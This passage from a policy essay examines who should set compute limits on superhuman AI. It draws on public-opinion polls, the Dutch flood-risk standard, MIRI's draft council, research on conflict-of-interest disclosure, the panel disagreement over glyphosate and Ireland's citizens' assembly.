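| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When developers may build superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Who should test AI for safety | 72% chose independent experts |
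| Pew | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Trust in the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |

The institute's 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety with people who would never accept it. The first group would need somebody to judge the proof, and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't say who. The question also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting, and fewer people might agree if it included delayed medical treatments or a lead for China.

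None of these questions was about who should set a compute limit. People may want independent experts to test a model without wanting them to decide which models are illegal. In a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) found moderately high trust in scientists, but only 52% of respondents thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking.

The polls also predate the calls for limits that AI companies made in late 2026, so opinion may have changed since. In August 2026 Amodei attributed the public's negative view of AI to "a crisis of trust", according to Kahn. If he is right, a body full of former AI company staff could struggle to gain public acceptance even if its thresholds were sound.

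### How much risk is a political choice

Suppose two experts agree that a training run of 10^25 FLOP has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One would allow it because the model might speed up medical research, and the other would forbid it. More testing can't settle their disagreement, which is about how much danger to accept and for what benefit. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued similarly in 1953 that scientists deciding whether evidence is strong enough must consider how bad a mistake would be.

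This is a good reason not to let experts decide everything, but it doesn't require legislators to calculate FLOP. Dutch law sets a maximum yearly risk of dying in a flood, one in 100,000 for people living behind the main dykes, and engineers work out how strong the dykes must be. A legislature could likewise set the acceptable risk from AI and let an expert body convert it into a compute limit. The conversion would be much less reliable than it is for dykes, because there is no equivalent for superintelligence of the long flood records that engineers use. The expert body would have to publish its range of estimates, and legislators would have to decide which end of the range to base the limit on.

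The same objection applies between countries. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China the only votes on its Executive Council, although a superintelligence could kill people everywhere. The drafters argue that the council reflects where power over AI lies. That may justify giving those two governments a veto, but it doesn't explain why Brazil or India should have no say over how much risk their citizens bear. Pew's medians also suggest many people elsewhere would distrust limits set in Washington and Beijing.

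Other countries could help choose the experts without gaining a veto. The EU's panel is a limited model. Of its 60 listed members, 11 are citizens of countries outside the European Economic Area, including two from the United States and one from China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but cannot set binding limits. Such a panel could publish its own estimate of the right limit and expose a council that ignored it.

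### Which remedies would help

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and researchers such as Pham-Kanter need the disclosures, but they don't remove bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this by having volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this than if they kept it secret, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from setting a compute limit, but the result suggests that a body should exclude members with large current interests as well as requiring disclosure.

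Balanced membership works only if the seats represent different interests. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, but Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to groups funded by drug companies. Similar ties exist in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. A "civil society" seat would therefore need the same financial checks as a scientist's seat.

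A duty to publish reasons makes political interference easier to see, though it would not have saved Nutt's job. For a limit on AI, the expert body should publish its recommendation before the minister decides. Otherwise, officials could ask for changes in private and then announce that they had followed the experts.

Comparing rival panels can reveal hidden assumptions. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. IARC used public studies and considered commercial mixtures, while EFSA assessed the pure chemical and also used unpublished company studies. The disagreement helped regulators see what to examine, but it also let each side in the political dispute cite the panel it preferred. An AI law should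 therefore specify which limit applies while two panels disagree, and the lower one would be safer.

Citizens' assemblies are better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to setting a numerical limit. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. In 2018, about 66% of voters chose to repeal it. An assembly could hear from AI experts and recommend how much risk the public should bear, or what evidence would justify lifting a ban on superintelligence. It would be too slow to revise a compute limit every six months, and its organisers would have to choose expert witnesses from the same small pool as an expert body would.
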